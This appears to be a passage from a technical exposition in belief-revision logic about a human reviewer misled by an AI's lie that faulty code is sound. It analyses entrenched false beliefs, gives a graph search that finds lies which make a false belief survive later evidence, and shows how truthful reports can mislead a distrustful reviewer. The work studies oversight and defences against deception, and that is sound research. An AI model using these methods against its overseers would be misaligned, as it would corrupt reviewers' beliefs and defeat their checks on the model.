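So all φ-worlds move above all ¬φ-worlds and each group keeps its order, which is exactly the definition of the radical upgrade ⇑φ. For the reviewer and the report ¬f, the result is

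((¬f, ¬l), T) ≺ ((¬f, l), T) ≺ ((f, ¬l), L) ≺ ((f, l), L)

Remove the labels T and L and this is the ranking that ⇑¬f gave in the previous section.

The proof never used the act that took place. The AI lied, so the actual pair is ((f, l), L), at the bottom. If the code had been sound, the actual pair would have contained T, but the reviewer's ranking would have been the same. A report's effect on her depends on its content and on her trust, expressed by T ≺ L, and not on whether it is true. An honest error and a lie with the same content therefore leave her with the same ranking of the four worlds.

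Van Ditmarsch models the credulous listener with the same acts, T and L, but this listener regards T as the only possible one. The reviser avoids contradiction because she thinks a lie is unlikely but still possible.

The proof yields a radical upgrade because the precondition of T is φ itself. Replacing φ in both preconditions with the statement that is true in exactly the best φ-worlds gives the conservative upgrade instead.

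When the model includes the AI and all three acts, the reviewer instead sorts her worlds into three tiers. Worlds where the AI believes ¬f come first, then those where it is undecided, then those where it believes f, with the old order kept inside each tier. If she has any world in which the AI believes the code is sound, she now believes whatever she previously believed conditional on the AI believing that. If she thinks the AI is usually right about code, she accepts ¬f. But if she thinks an AI that believes this code is sound has probably overlooked the fault, she goes on believing f, and the lie fails even though she takes the report as sincere.

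### The axiom for belief after a lie

As with the upgrades, an axiom lets us compute the listener's beliefs after a lie from her beliefs before it. Write [lie φ]χ for "χ holds after a lie that φ", and [truth φ]χ for "χ holds after a true announcement of φ", both by the outside speaker. For the credulous listener, van Ditmarsch's axiom is

[lie φ]Bψ ↔ (¬φ → B[truth φ]ψ)

The formula includes the condition ¬φ because a lie of this kind can occur only where φ is false. The rest of the formula means that, because she takes the lie for a true announcement, she believes ψ after the lie exactly when she believed beforehand that ψ would hold after a true announcement.

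For the revising listener, conditional belief takes the place of belief:

[lie φ]Bψ ↔ (¬φ → B^φ [truth φ]ψ)

This holds as long as φ is true in at least one of her worlds. After the lie, her most plausible pairs are the worlds in best(φ), each paired with the act T, so she believes ψ if ψ holds in all of those pairs. The axiom for a true announcement is the same except that it has φ instead of ¬φ before the arrow. If ψ is a plain fact, the announcement doesn't affect it, and B^φ [truth φ]ψ reduces to B^φ ψ. Conditional on ¬f, the reviewer believed that the log was intact, so after the lie that there is no fault, she believes that the log is intact and the code is sound.

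(Van Ditmarsch puts this second axiom in a footnote, with φ printed for ψ on the left. His definition of conditional belief there picks out the best worlds overall and then keeps those where φ is true. The reviewer's best world has a fault, so on that definition she would be left with no worlds and would believe everything, like the credulous listener. The axiom needs the best φ-worlds.)

If φ is false in all her worlds, every pair contains L. Her ranking doesn't change, and she concludes that the speaker lied. So a reviser can catch a lie only when she has ruled out its content, not when she merely finds it implausible.

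### Revising without a ranking, with several people

Planning systems that predict what several agents will believe after an action usually store everyone's beliefs in a single model, which has arrows between possible worlds but doesn't rank the worlds by plausibility. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, Thielscher and Son (2026) ask how such a model should change when one agent comes to believe φ. They adapt the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates to this setting and add a requirement that one agent's revision should not make anyone's consistent beliefs inconsistent. They then test three revision operators.

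The first, full-meet revision, adds φ if the agent doesn't already believe ¬φ. If she does, it starts again from a model in which nobody believes anything about the facts beyond logical truths, and adds φ to that. It satisfies the adapted AGM postulates, but after the report ¬f the reviewer loses her opinion of the log, and her colleagues lose everything they believed about the code. If she then hears f, the operator starts again from the same kind of model, and she recovers her belief in the fault but not her opinion of the log. This violates Darwiche and Pearl's postulate C2, under which hearing f would have restored both of her original beliefs, as it does after either soft upgrade.

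Their second operator also satisfies the AGM group, but it satisfies C1 and C2 only under extra conditions. The third satisfies all the postulates, provided its rule for editing single worlds satisfies the classical ones. This operator changes the facts in each world that the agent takes seriously just enough to make φ true. The reviewer takes only (f, ¬l) seriously, and the lie turns this world into (¬f, ¬l). The true report l then turns it into (¬f, l), and the true report f then turns that into (f, l). The last row of the table of listeners shows these beliefs.

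Consistent revision is therefore possible without a ranking, but the operator then determines how the listener revises. Thielscher and Son point out that a plausibility model contains each agent's own policy for revising, while their models contain none. Suppose a second reviewer shares the first one's beliefs but would suspect the log if she heard that the code is sound. A ranking can represent her suspicion, but the third operator treats the two reviewers alike unless we write that suspicion into the model as a general rule linking the facts.

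### Lies about beliefs

So far φ has been a plain fact. A speaker can also lie about what someone believes, and then the announcement may change whether φ is true.

Suppose the AI tells the reviewer, "The code has no fault, and you don't believe that." The first half is false, but the second half is true when the AI says it, because she believes there is a fault. Logicians call such statements Moorean, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Since the second half holds in all four of her worlds, the whole statement is true in exactly the ¬f-worlds, and her ranking changes just as it would after the plain lie ¬f. She now believes there is no fault, but she can't believe the whole statement, since she would have to believe ¬f and also believe that she doesn't. She can still believe that the statement was true when the AI made it. Van Ditmarsch therefore counts a Moorean lie as successful if the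 listener comes to believe the factual half.

Hedged statements behave differently. Suppose Bob tells Alice that she might be wrong in believing the door is closed. If the door is open, the possibility he raises is true when he speaks. But his hint makes her suspend judgement, and the possibility becomes false because she no longer believes the door is closed. Now suppose he tells her instead that the door might be open without her believing it. If that possibility is true, it stays true, because a hint doesn't make her believe the door is open. Belardinelli and Zhang prove both results in general.

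Van Ditmarsch's longest example is a riddle. Anne and Bill each hear a natural number in private, and both know the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, so she thinks he has 1 or 3, and he thinks she has 2 or 4.

In one version Anne opens with the lie "I know your number." This would be true only if she had 0, because then Bill would have to have 1, but Bill has ruled out 0. A credulous Bill now believes everything. A sceptical Bill and a revising Bill both keep their beliefs about the numbers. The revising Bill does so because her claim is true in none of his worlds, so he has none to make more plausible. Van Ditmarsch notes informally that Bill still has a reason to think that Anne has 2. If she had 4, she would have known that Bill had 3 or 5 and could not believe her. If she had 2, she could hope that he had 1, in which case he would have believed her.

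In another version, Anne begins by truthfully saying, "I do not know your number." Bill learns nothing from this, but if he had 1, he would learn that she doesn't have 0 and so must have 2. Bill then lies and says, "I know your number." Anne believes him, concludes that he has 1, and sincerely but wrongly announces that she knows his number. Bill works out from her error that she has 2, since with 4 she could not have believed him. His claim to know her number, which was a lie when he made it, is now true because of her mistaken reply.

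A third complication arises when a speaker reports her own beliefs. Under the definitions, an AI that is undecided about the fault bluffs if it reports "there is no fault" but lies if it reports "I believe there is no fault". The second report is a lie because, in the models, a speaker who doesn't believe something also believes that she doesn't, so the AI believes its report is false. Van Ditmarsch would rather call both reports bluffs, and he gives a procedure that strips the outer "I believe" from an announcement before classifying it.

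The models also assume that whoever believes something believes that she believes it. This rules out some honest errors about one's own mind. Belardinelli and Zhang describe an employer who professes a belief in gender equality but consistently favours one group when hiring. On one description, he believes that group is better qualified but wrongly believes that he has no such belief, a state of mind that a plausibility model can't represent.

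### What van Ditmarsch leaves out

Van Ditmarsch follows Augustine in defining a lie by the intention to deceive, but his formal model leaves out the intention and counts any announcement the speaker believes false as a lie. His listeners also reason perfectly and every message arrives intact, so keeping a false story straight or checking one takes no effort, and nobody mistakes a garbled message for a dishonest one. In the model, the AI truthfully announcing ¬f is also indistinguishable from an outsider announcing that the AI believes ¬f.

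These models also lack degrees of confidence. A listener believes a lie completely or not at all, and hearing it again, or from someone else, doesn't strengthen her belief. He thinks modelling that effect would take a logic of induction.

Even when van Ditmarsch's listeners detect a lie, as Bill does, they don't change how they treat the speaker. Suppose a colleague shows the reviewer the fault and she revises her beliefs by a radical upgrade with f. If the AI then repeats that there is no fault, she still ranks T above L and believes the AI again. Van Ditmarsch describes a similar case from the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which the hero asserts something, then its opposite, then the first thing again, and his listeners believe him each time. As a remedy, van Ditmarsch suggests models that keep the history of announcements, so that people can adapt to the number of lies they have detected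 or suspected.

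## When a false belief counts as entrenched, and how to check for it

A lie does lasting harm when the false belief it creates survives later evidence. Every false belief can be removed by some true information, so we can't define an entrenched belief as one that resists all true information.

### Why no false belief withstands every truth

Suppose the reviewer falsely believes a plain factual claim ψ. Then ¬ψ is true, and someone could report it. Soft upgrades never delete the actual world, so at least one ¬ψ-world remains. Either upgrade would put the best ¬ψ-worlds on top, and she would drop ψ. In the earlier terms, a belief that withstood every truth would be safe, and a safe belief is always true, because the worlds where it must hold include the actual one.

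The reviewer's beliefs about her own beliefs need a separate argument because the Success postulate can fail for them. Van Benthem and Smets call it the most controversial of the AGM postulates for this reason. After the lie ¬f, the reviewer believes "if the code has a fault, I believe it has one". This is false, since there is a fault and she doesn't believe it. If a colleague points this out, she comes to believe in the fault and still believes the conditional, which is now true. In general, a colleague could tell her all the facts at once by saying "there is a fault, and someone altered the log." That puts (f, l) alone on top, and everything she then believes is true.

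Whether a false belief can last therefore depends on which truths the overseer can learn. Perhaps someone will examine the log but nobody will ever open the library that contains the fault.

### Entrenchment relative to a set of reports

The following definition and the results we derive from it about the reviewer are our own. Let R be the finite set of reports that could still reach the overseer, each a true statement about plain facts. A false belief ψ is *entrenched relative to R* if she believes ψ now and would still believe it after any finite sequence of reports from R, in any order and with any repetitions.

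To write this as a formula, we borrow two symbols from propositional dynamic logic, a logic of programs. A union α ∪ β means "do α or β", and a star α* means "do α any finite number of times, possibly none". If R contains φ₁ to φₖ and the overseer uses radical upgrades, ψ is entrenched when

¬ψ ∧ [(⇑φ₁ ∪ … ∪ ⇑φₖ)*]Bψ

holds at the actual world. For a conservative overseer, replace ⇑ with ↑. (If R included statements about her beliefs, each upgrade would need a test in front of it, to check that the report is still true when it arrives.)

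A belief is not entrenched if at least one sequence would remove it, even if nobody is likely to send that sequence and even if the overseer would later readopt the belief.

Seven non-trivial statements are true at (f, l). The table shows whether each one makes the reviewer give up ¬f if it is the only report she receives after the lie ¬f. She treats the lie and the later report the same way.

| True report | Radical reviewer | Conservative reviewer |
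|---|---|---|
| There is a fault and someone altered the log | drops ¬f | drops ¬f |
| There is a fault | drops ¬f | drops ¬f |
| Someone altered the log | keeps ¬f | drops ¬f |
| There is a fault or someone altered the log | keeps ¬f | drops ¬f |
| If there is a fault, someone altered the log | keeps ¬f | keeps ¬f |
| If someone altered the log, there is a fault | keeps ¬f | keeps ¬f |
| There is a fault if and only if someone altered the log | keeps ¬f | keeps ¬f |

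If l is the only report available, ¬f is entrenched for the radical reviewer, because hearing l again changes nothing, but ¬f is not entrenched for the conservative reviewer.

Radical upgrades allow a shortcut. True reports about plain facts can't conflict, because the actual world satisfies them all. After she upgrades on several of them, in any order, her most plausible worlds are the initially most plausible worlds where all of them are true. So ψ is entrenched relative to R exactly when she believes ψ now and would believe it conditional on every conjunction of reports from R.

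The radical upgrade also made ¬f a strong belief, so only reports that jointly imply f can remove it. For example, "someone altered the log" and "if someone altered the log, there is a fault" remove the belief only in combination, so testing reports one at a time would not reveal this.

The conservative reviewer keeps ¬f exactly when every report in R is compatible with the world she finds most plausible, (¬f, ¬l). There are eight true statements, counting the trivial one, so there are 256 possible sets R. The false belief ¬f is entrenched relative to 28 of these sets for the radical reviewer and 16 for the conservative one, all of which are among the 28.

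The conservative reviewer can keep her false belief about the log even when the radical reviewer corrects hers. Suppose R contains "there is a fault" and "if there is a fault, someone altered the log", which together imply l. After the lie, the conservative reviewer's ranking is (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l). When she hears the first report, she moves (f, ¬l) to the top. The second report is false in that world, so she moves the best world where it is true, (¬f, ¬l), back to the top, which restores her original ranking. However often she hears the two reports, she never concludes that someone altered the log. The radical reviewer concludes it once she has heard both. The conservative reviewer would alternate between the same two worlds if she had never heard the lie, so the lie isn't the cause.

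### The older notion of epistemic entrenchment

Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson used "entrenchment" in 1988 in a different sense, for a ranking of a believer's beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. They designed it for contraction, the AGM operation that removes a belief without adding its negation. To stop believing "ψ and χ", she must give up at least one of the two, and she gives up the less entrenched one. The ranking also governs revision through what van Benthem and Smets call the Levi identity, by which revising by φ means first contracting by ¬φ and then adding φ.

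In a plausibility order, one belief is more entrenched than another if the best world where it is false ranks below the best world where the other is false. After the radical upgrade with ¬f, the best world with an altered log is in second place and the best world with a fault is in third, so "no fault" is more entrenched than "log intact". With the conservative upgrade instead, the two worlds swap places. If the reviewer then learns that at least one of the two beliefs is false, she gives up "log intact" if her upgrade was radical and "no fault" if it was conservative.

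Gärdenfors and Makinson's relation describes only the believer. It covers true beliefs as well as false ones, and it doesn't depend on the actual world or on which reports might arrive. The rule linking it to entrenchment relative to R is that a believer who learns χ believes ψ exactly when "if χ then ψ" is more entrenched, in their sense, than "if χ then ¬ψ". A radical overseer's false belief ψ is entrenched relative to R when the first conditional is more entrenched than the second for every conjunction χ of reports from R, including the empty one.

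Contraction would also let the reviewer suspend judgement on the fault, which soft upgrades can't do. *Playing with Knowledge and Belief* (Fiutek 2013) defines three contractions as operations on plausibility models.

### Searching the graph of rankings

A finite set of worlds has finitely many plausibility rankings. Four worlds have 75 possible rankings, 24 of them without ties, and eight worlds have 545,835, 40,320 of them without ties. We can treat each ranking as a node in a graph and draw an arrow for each report from the ranking before the report to the ranking after it.

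We can check whether ψ is entrenched relative to R with a breadth-first search. The search starts at the overseer's present ranking and follows the arrows for reports in R, visiting each ranking at most once. If it reaches a ranking in which she doesn't believe ψ, the path to that ranking is a shortest correction. If it runs out of new rankings first, ψ is entrenched.

We can also ask whether the AI could bring her into such a state. Let A be the set of statements, true or false, that the AI might make.

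1. Mark every ranking in which she does not believe ψ.
2. Mark every ranking from which a report in R leads to a marked one, and repeat until nothing new gets a mark. The false belief ψ is entrenched in exactly the rankings that remain unmarked.
3. Search forward from her present ranking, along the arrows for statements in A, for an unmarked ranking.

*To Be Announced* (2020) similarly formulates a planning problem as the question of whether an initial condition δ implies ⟨τ*⟩γ, where ⟨τ*⟩γ means that some finite sequence of the available actions τ reaches the goal γ. In our case, the actions are upgrades with statements in A, and the goal is the formula for entrenchment.

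The amount of computation depends on the number of arrows. Four worlds have 75 rankings and allow 15 statements that are true in at least one world, so the full graph has 75 × 15 = 1,125 arrows. Eight worlds allow 255 such statements and give about 139 million arrows, which an ordinary computer can handle. Four yes-or-no facts give sixteen worlds, which have about 5.3 × 10¹⁵ rankings. Beyond three facts, the search is practical only if A and R are small enough that most rankings can't be reached.

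The reviewer starts without ties and soft upgrades never create any, so she stays among the 24 rankings that have none. If the AI may say anything, it can move her to any of the 24. *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) gives a method that works for both upgrades. The AI reports single worlds one after another, starting with the one that should end up last and finishing with the one that should end up first. But a true report about plain facts cannot move any world from below the actual world to above it, because both upgrades satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's postulates C1, C3 and C4.

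In 9 of the 24 rankings, ¬f is entrenched relative to {l}. These are the rankings with a ¬f-world on top and (¬f, l) above (f, l). The lie ¬f takes the radical reviewer to one of the nine. It doesn't take the conservative reviewer there, however often the AI repeats it. But the search finds a different lie that does so in one step: "There is no fault, although someone did alter the log." Her ranking becomes

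(¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l)

and news of the tampering no longer helps, because the AI has already conceded it.

For larger problems, programs usually store the reports as formulas instead of listing worlds. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) gives the complexity of working out whether someone believes a statement after a given sequence of reports. The problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete for both upgrades. This means a program could solve it in polynomial time if it could call a solver for NP problems, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem that can be solved this way. Comparing two worlds takes only polynomial time for radical upgrades, because the higher-ranked world is the one where the latest report they disagree on is true. For conservative upgrades the comparison is Dᵖ-hard, and so at least as hard as any NP problem, because we have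 to know whether a world was among the best φ-worlds when φ arrived, which depends on all the other worlds.

Another check is whether the lie has left any trace in the ranking. If the radical reviewer hears ¬f and then f, her ranking is the same as if she had heard only f. *Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) shows that it is coNP-complete to decide whether the first of a series of radical upgrades has become redundant in this way, even for a series of two.

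### Planning with plausibility models

The search for a damaging series of announcements is a problem in epistemic planning, the study of how to find sequences of actions that lead to a goal about what agents know or believe. *Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2013) does this with plausibility models for a single agent. Its actions are event models, like the ranked sets of possible acts used earlier for lies, but they can also change the facts.

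Andersen and colleagues give the example of a woman at the top of an unlit staircase who wants to reach the basement unharmed. She believes that the light bulb works but isn't sure. A *weak* plan only has to succeed if things go well, so walking down in the dark is a weak plan. A *strong* plan has to succeed whatever happens, and she has none unless she can replace the bulb. The sensible plan is to flick the switch and then go down, which falls between the two. They call this a *strong plausibility* plan, because it succeeds if every action has one of the outcomes she finds most plausible.

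Andersen and colleagues' algorithm builds a tree that alternates between her choice of action and the outcomes she could observe. It abandons a branch when it reaches a state equivalent to an earlier one on that branch. The tree is always finite because worlds with the same facts can be merged, so a model with n basic facts needs at most 2ⁿ worlds. They prove that the algorithm finds a plan of the requested strength whenever one exists. They also cite a result that deciding whether a strong plan exists is complete for doubly exponential time in an earlier version of their framework, which lacked plausibility.

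In their framework, the agent who holds the beliefs also makes the plan, whereas in the search above the AI plans and the overseer holds the beliefs. The finiteness argument still applies if the AI knows both the facts and the overseer's ranking, because the model then has to represent only her beliefs.

A reviewer who plans her own checks with this method has nothing to prompt her to plan again if she has accepted the lie and the log has been altered. Andersen and colleagues suggest making a new plan when an action turns out unexpectedly, but she expects the log to show no fault, and the altered log shows none.

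### Several believers and the limits of checking

With several agents, merging no longer keeps the models small, because two worlds with the same facts may differ in what one agent believes about another's beliefs, and such differences can continue without end. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that the plan existence problem, whether any plan reaches the goal, is undecidable even for two agents and actions that change no facts, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Even checking a formula in a given model becomes undecidable if the formula may repeat such actions with a star, as *Reasoning About Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete* (2025) notes. The star does not cause this problem in the definition of entrenchment, because soft upgrades never add worlds.

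Researchers have tried to recover decidability by restricting the preconditions of actions, for example by limiting their modal depth, the number of nested layers of belief. The precondition ¬f has depth 0, and "the AI believes ¬f" has depth 1. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, settled the last open case by proving that planning is undecidable even if preconditions have depth at most 1 and no action changes the facts. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, in which each tile has one string of symbols on top and another below. The solver must line up tiles, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows read the same, and no algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether this is possible. Achilleos encodes the two rows as two chains of worlds. A plan first lengthens the chains tile by tile and then removes matching symbols from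 their ends, so it succeeds only if the rows match.

Several restricted versions are decidable:

| Restriction | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions of depth 0 | decidable; PSPACE-complete if actions change no facts | *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* |
| One agent with negative introspection (she knows what she doesn't know), no changes of fact | NP-complete | Achilleos |
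| Separable actions, where no two preconditions can be true together | decidable | Achilleos |

These results are for models without plausibility rankings. Thielscher and Son point out that there is no established theory of how such models should change when an action reveals a false belief. The NP result depends on the lack of a ranking, because without one an action by a single introspective agent can only remove worlds, so no plan needs more steps than there are worlds. An upgrade instead reorders worlds, and a later upgrade may undo the change.

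In van Ditmarsch's models of public lying, each world allows only one of the listed acts. This makes the models separable, so the search stays finite even with several listeners who have rankings. With private lies, worlds can multiply, because a colleague who wasn't in the room may think that nothing was said, and that is possible in every world. If the precondition for a lie is that the statement is false, it has depth 0, and the problem remains decidable for models without rankings. If the precondition is that the AI *believes* the statement is false, it has depth 1. Achilleos proved that no general algorithm exists for the class that includes private lies of this kind, though they might still form an easier special case.

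Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, restrict the agents' knowledge instead of the actions. They require that whenever one agent knows that a second knows φ, the second also knows that the first knows φ. This makes planning decidable and suits teams that act openly. It is of little use for studying lies, though, because their logic deals with knowledge, which can't be false.

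*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) limits how many layers of belief about belief the planner can reason about and gives a sound and complete algorithm for finding plans within that limit. Two layers are enough to express that the reviewer believes the AI believes its own report.

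## Adjusting the upgrade to trust in the source

So far the reviewer has handled every report the same way, whether it came from the AI or a colleague. An overseer could instead choose which upgrade to apply, or whether to apply one at all, based on how much she trusts the source.

### From three levels of trust to a theory of attitudes

Baltag and Smets match each of the three operations to a level of trust in the source. Deletion fits a source the listener considers infallible. A radical upgrade fits one she trusts strongly but considers fallible. A conservative upgrade fits one she barely trusts, such as a rumour.

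Rodenhäuser (2014), in *A Matter of Trust*, illustrates the levels with an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Someone might learn that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a television documentary, from *Nature*, or by going there and seeing them. The content is the same, but her belief is firmer in each case than in the one before. Rodenhäuser suggests minimal trust for the documentary, strong trust for *Nature* and infallible trust for her own eyes.

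Baltag, Rodenhäuser and Smets (2012), in *Doxastic Attitudes as Belief Revision Policies*, had already turned this idea into a general theory, which Rodenhäuser's thesis develops. A *dynamic attitude* is a rule that takes a ranking and a statement φ and returns a new ranking. It represents what the listener would do if a given source told her φ. The rule must meet four conditions:

- Hearing φ twice in a row from the source has the same effect as hearing it once, so the theory leaves no room for an effect of repetition.
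- Worlds that she has already ruled out make no difference.
- A contradiction either changes nothing or leaves her with no worlds.
- If a rule is a dynamic attitude, so is its opposite, which treats φ as the original rule treats ¬φ.

Each attitude of trust has a *fixed point*, the state of mind in which hearing φ from that source would change nothing. If the overseer has not already ruled φ out, the fixed point is knowledge of φ for infallible trust, strong belief in φ for strong trust, and plain belief in φ for minimal trust. Her trust in the source therefore determines how firmly she believes φ after the report.

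The theory also covers sources that she doesn't fully trust. Under *neutrality* she ignores whatever the source says. Under *distrust* she upgrades with ¬φ when she hears φ. Under *semi-trust* the best φ-worlds join the most plausible worlds without displacing them. Many people treat weather forecasts this way. If they expect sun and hear that it will rain, they pack an umbrella without being convinced.

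The table applies these attitudes to the AI's false report that there is no fault. In the last column, a colleague the reviewer trusts has told her that someone altered the log. The sign ≈ marks a tie.

| Attitude to the AI | Ranking after "no fault" | Verdict at once | Verdict after l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible trust | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) | no fault | no fault |
| Strong trust | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) | no fault | no fault |
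| Minimal trust | (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l) | no fault | fault |
| Semi-trust | (f, ¬l) ≈ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l) | undecided | fault |
| Neutrality | (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l) | fault | fault |
| Strong distrust | (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) | fault | fault |

The lower rows look better only because the report is false. If the code were sound and someone had altered the log, only the first two rows would end with the right verdict.

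Unlike the soft upgrades, semi-trust lets the reviewer suspend judgement. Rodenhäuser proves that a reviewer limited to attitudes that always produce belief in φ when φ is possible cannot reach every ranking. For example, if she has only two worlds and ranks one strictly above the other, she can never come to rank them equally. If semi-trust is added to infallible and minimal trust, suitable reports can bring her to any ranking of any of her worlds.

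He also places *moderate trust*, which Booth and Meyer had introduced as restrained revision, between strong and minimal trust. It is a conservative upgrade that also breaks every tie between a φ-world and a ¬φ-world in favour of the φ-world. This solves the problem with the red bird, because it breaks the tie between the two non-birds and we still believe that the animal is red after the expert's verdict. The reviewer starts without ties, so moderate and minimal trust have the same effect on her beliefs.

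### Misleading a distrustful listener with the truth

Distrust works well against the liars in Raymond Smullyan's logic puzzles, because everything they say is false. It works badly against a source that chooses its words. Suppose that the reviewer strongly distrusts the AI, that the AI has worked this out, and that it wants her to approve the code. It truthfully reports the fault. She upgrades with ¬f and gets

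(¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l)

which is the ranking that the lie produces in a reviewer who strongly trusts the AI. News of the tampering doesn't help her either.

Saying ¬φ to a distrusting reviewer has the same effect as saying φ to a trusting one. An AI that can say anything can therefore still move a distrusting reviewer to any of the 24 rankings without ties, as in the previous section. Distrust protects her only while the AI is wrong or unsure about her attitude. Neutrality protects her whatever the AI believes about her attitude, but then she learns nothing from the AI.

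In Rodenhäuser's example, from the film *Pirates of the Caribbean*, Jack Sparrow truthfully tells two guards that he means to steal a ship. One guard distrusts him and concludes that the claim must be false, since a thief would hardly announce his plan. Rodenhäuser calls this a "sincere lie" and explains it by separating two norms. A speaker who asserts φ is *sincere* if he believes φ, and *honest* towards a listener if he already has the attitude to φ that she will have after hearing him. If she distrusts him, she will come to believe ¬φ, so honesty requires him to believe ¬φ as well, and nothing he says to her can be both sincere and honest. On van Ditmarsch's definition, Sparrow does not lie, because he believes what he says.

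Strong trust also makes it harder for the AI to be honest. If the reviewer strongly trusts the AI, its report ¬f gives her a strong belief in ¬f, so the AI is honest only if it strongly believes ¬f itself. Rodenhäuser found that a speaker who believes φ only weakly can still be sincere, honest and persuasive by saying "I know that φ", where "know" means safe belief. This works because anyone who believes φ also strongly believes that her belief in φ is safe. To illustrate, he supposes that George W. Bush believed, but not strongly, that there were weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and said that he knew it. Rodenhäuser suspects that the missing norm is a duty to disclose one's evidence, which his models can't yet represent.

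### The hedged upgrade

Trust and distrust, as described so far, apply to the AI as a whole, but the reviewer may have a more specific doubt. If the AI's verdict rests on the test log, the verdict is only as good as the log. So when the AI says that there is no fault, she can apply a radical upgrade with "if the log is intact, there is no fault". This is false only in (f, ¬l). She moves that world to the bottom and leaves the others in their old order:

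(¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l)

For now she believes that there is no fault, because she still trusts the log. When she learns that someone altered it, the most plausible remaining world is (f, l), so she suspects a fault again and all her beliefs are true. The AI's report was false, but she hedged by taking from it only a conditional, which is true in the actual world, so her upgrade was truthful.

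Minimal trust also brings her back to f when she learns of the tampering. The hedge does better than minimal trust if she hears about the fault first. After either soft upgrade with ¬f, a colleague who shows her the fault takes her to (f, ¬l), and she goes on trusting the log. After the hedged upgrade, the best world with a fault is (f, l), so she infers that someone tampered with the log. The actual world is second in her ranking, so any true report about plain facts that rules out her top world leads her directly to the whole truth. If she applies radical upgrades to later reports, her false belief ¬f is entrenched relative to 16 of the 256 possible sets of true reports, compared with 28 after the plain radical upgrade.

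A conservative reviewer gains nothing by upgrading on the conditional instead of on ¬f. The most plausible world where either one holds is (¬f, ¬l), so she promotes the same world in both cases.

The hedge helps only if she has already represented the possibility that the source is bad. A reviewer who has never thought of tampering has only two worlds, both with an intact log. In those worlds the conditional is equivalent to ¬f, so the hedged upgrade is the same as the plain one. Each additional way a source can fail adds a yes-or-no fact and doubles the number of worlds. With five sources that can each go wrong in one way, she needs 64 worlds to think about a single fault.

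The hedge also protects her only against tampering with the log. Suppose that nobody touched the log and the AI lied about what was in it. The actual world is then (f, ¬l), which she has just ranked last, and when she sees the fault she will wrongly conclude that someone altered the log. If the AI had instead inspected the code line by line, she would respond to news of tampering by dropping a verdict that never depended on the log. And the hedge restores only what she already believed given l. Her colleague, who ranks (¬f, l) above (f, l), would still believe that the code is sound after hedging in the same way and learning of the tampering.

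(Strictly speaking, hedging isn't a dynamic attitude. If the AI reports a contradiction, "if the log is intact, then" followed by that contradiction is equivalent to l, so a hedging reviewer concludes that the log is bad. Rodenhäuser's third condition allows her only to ignore the contradiction or to lose all her worlds. Her conclusion seems the more sensible response.)

### What the source is in a position to know

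Aaron Hunter and Richard Booth's *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) gives a general method, trust-sensitive revision, for weakening a report before revising by it. For each source, the listener divides her worlds into cells. She trusts the source to distinguish worlds in different cells but not worlds in the same cell. When she hears φ, she widens it to the statement true at exactly the worlds whose cells contain a φ-world, then revises by that statement.

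Suppose the reviewer trusts the AI about the fault only if the log is intact. Then (f, ¬l) and (¬f, ¬l) are in separate cells, while (f, l) and (¬f, l) share one. The report ¬f is true in only one of the two worlds in the shared cell, so she adds the other, (f, l). The widened report is the hedge, "if the log is intact, there is no fault". The method even works on the more elaborate lie from the previous section, "There is no fault, although someone did alter the log." She widens it to "someone altered the log" and ends up believing the truth.

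The widened statement always follows from the original, so the overseer never accepts more than the source said. It is consistent whenever φ is, and true whenever the source errs only about distinctions she doesn't trust it to draw. She may not come to believe φ itself, so the Success postulate fails. Hunter also replaces the cells with numerical distances between worlds, which let the overseer compare how much she trusts different sources.

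*A Logic of Expertise* (2021) lets the listener reason about the same idea. A source is an expert on φ if it can correctly determine, in every possible world, whether φ is true. A false report may still be *sound*, meaning true once we allow for the source's lack of expertise. With the cells above, the AI is an expert on whether someone altered the log but not on whether there is a fault.

Trust-sensitive revision requires the listener to know the cells beforehand. *Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth 2022) lets her work out the facts and the sources' expertise together, from reports about several cases. Suppose the AI reports no fault in each of two programs, and a fully reliable colleague finds a fault in the first. The listener treats every report as sound, so she must conclude that the AI is no expert on faults. A source's expertise is the same in every case, so the AI's report on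 the second program no longer gives her reason to believe that program has no fault.

This protects her, but it does so by treating a liar as incompetent. An AI that can identify every fault but lies about one looks to her like an AI that can't tell faulty code from sound code. She then discards all its verdicts on faults, including the true ones.

### Refusing a report outright

A listener can also refuse a report. *Credibility limited revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) gives five constructions for revision that allows this and characterises them with axioms. *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic* (Booth, Fermé and colleagues) gives the version based on worlds. The listener has a set of credible worlds, which includes all those at the top of her ranking. If φ is true in some credible world, she moves to the best credible worlds where φ is true, and otherwise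 she changes nothing.

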